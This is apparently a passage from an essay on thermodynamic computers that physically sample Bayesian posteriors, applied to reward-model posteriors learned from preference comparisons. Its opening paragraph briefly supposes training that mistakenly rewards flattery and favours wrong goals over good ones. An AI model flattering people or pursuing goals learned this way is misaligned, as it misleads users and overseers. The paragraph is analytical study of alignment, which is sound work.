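Talk of an entropic force also distracts from other failures. If good and bad goals lead to exactly the same behaviour during training, good goals have no advantage in accuracy, and more data doesn't change the odds. If developers reward flattery by mistake, training favours the wrong goals without any entropic force, and more training makes the problem worse. A defender can reply that the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy is meant to be mathematical, as in singular learning theory, rather than metaphorical. The claim would then need estimates of how complex good and bad goals are in real networks, and an argument that gradient training is similar enough to sampling from a posterior.

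### Computers whose energy is the negative log-posterior

An engineer can make the energy of a posterior physical by building a machine that has it. Aifer, Duffield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Bayesian Inference*, propose electronic circuits for this purpose. They start from the Langevin algorithm, which samples a posterior by repeatedly moving the parameters a little towards higher probability and adding random noise. The same equation describes a strongly damped physical system in contact with a heat bath. They therefore want a system whose potential energy U satisfies

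U/(kT) = −ln(posterior density)

After the system settles, its state at a given moment is a sample from the posterior. One reads the state by measuring a voltage or a current.

One of their designs is for logistic regression with a Gaussian prior. Learning a linear reward from comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model is the same statistical problem, so in principle the design could also sample a reward posterior. In the example where three of the four annotators preferred the park, the posterior for the park's lead in reward peaks at 0.51, and the log-posterior is 1.99 lower at a lead of 2. At 300 kelvin, the engineer would have to give the state representing a lead of 2 an extra 8.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Thermal noise would then bring the system near that state about 14 percent as often as near the peak.

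Such a machine passes the tests that the reward posterior failed. Its energy is in joules, it exchanges energy with its surroundings, and an engineer can measure its components without taking any samples. Relative entropy also has a physical meaning here. Aifer and colleagues show that the excess free energy of a system out of equilibrium is kT times the relative entropy of its current distribution from the posterior. If a three-state device were switched abruptly from equal probabilities to the energies for 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, it would dissipate 0.107 × kT, or 4.4 × 10⁻²² joules, as it settled. A slower switch would dissipate less.

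The actual circuits follow this recipe less literally. Aifer and colleagues note that random number generators would replace the heat bath, and that their power has to be included in the energy consumption. The temperature in the formula is therefore not the temperature of the circuit board. In their simplest circuit, which handles Gaussian distributions, the samples are currents through inductors. These currents would be independent if the energy stored in the inductors determined the distribution, but the resistors and the injected noise together make them correlated. The "energy" in the formula is therefore an effective energy, not the energy stored in the inductors.

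They tested the designs in simulation and did not build them. Under their assumptions, the time to draw a sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The usual digital method for the Gaussian case inverts a matrix, which takes time that grows faster than the square of that number.

*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) describes a system of electrical resonators, each with its own source of Gaussian noise. In *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues derive general limits on how far such machines can reduce energy use, running time and error together. Reaching these limits requires controls that depend on the final distribution, which is the answer the machine is meant to find. They therefore develop nearly optimal controls that don't require knowing it, and demonstrate them on matrix inversion.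 The most recent of these papers, *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling*, appeared in October 2026.

Nitrogen molecules already have energies, which explain how the molecules are distributed. In a thermodynamic computer, the engineer starts with the posterior and builds an energy to match, so the energy is physical only because someone built it. An ordinary computer can sample the same posterior without any component that has this energy. Building the energy physically also makes the posterior no more likely to be correct. A machine built to the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir printed in 2007, with a uniform prior, would settle most often near reward functions that are high everywhere, as software would.
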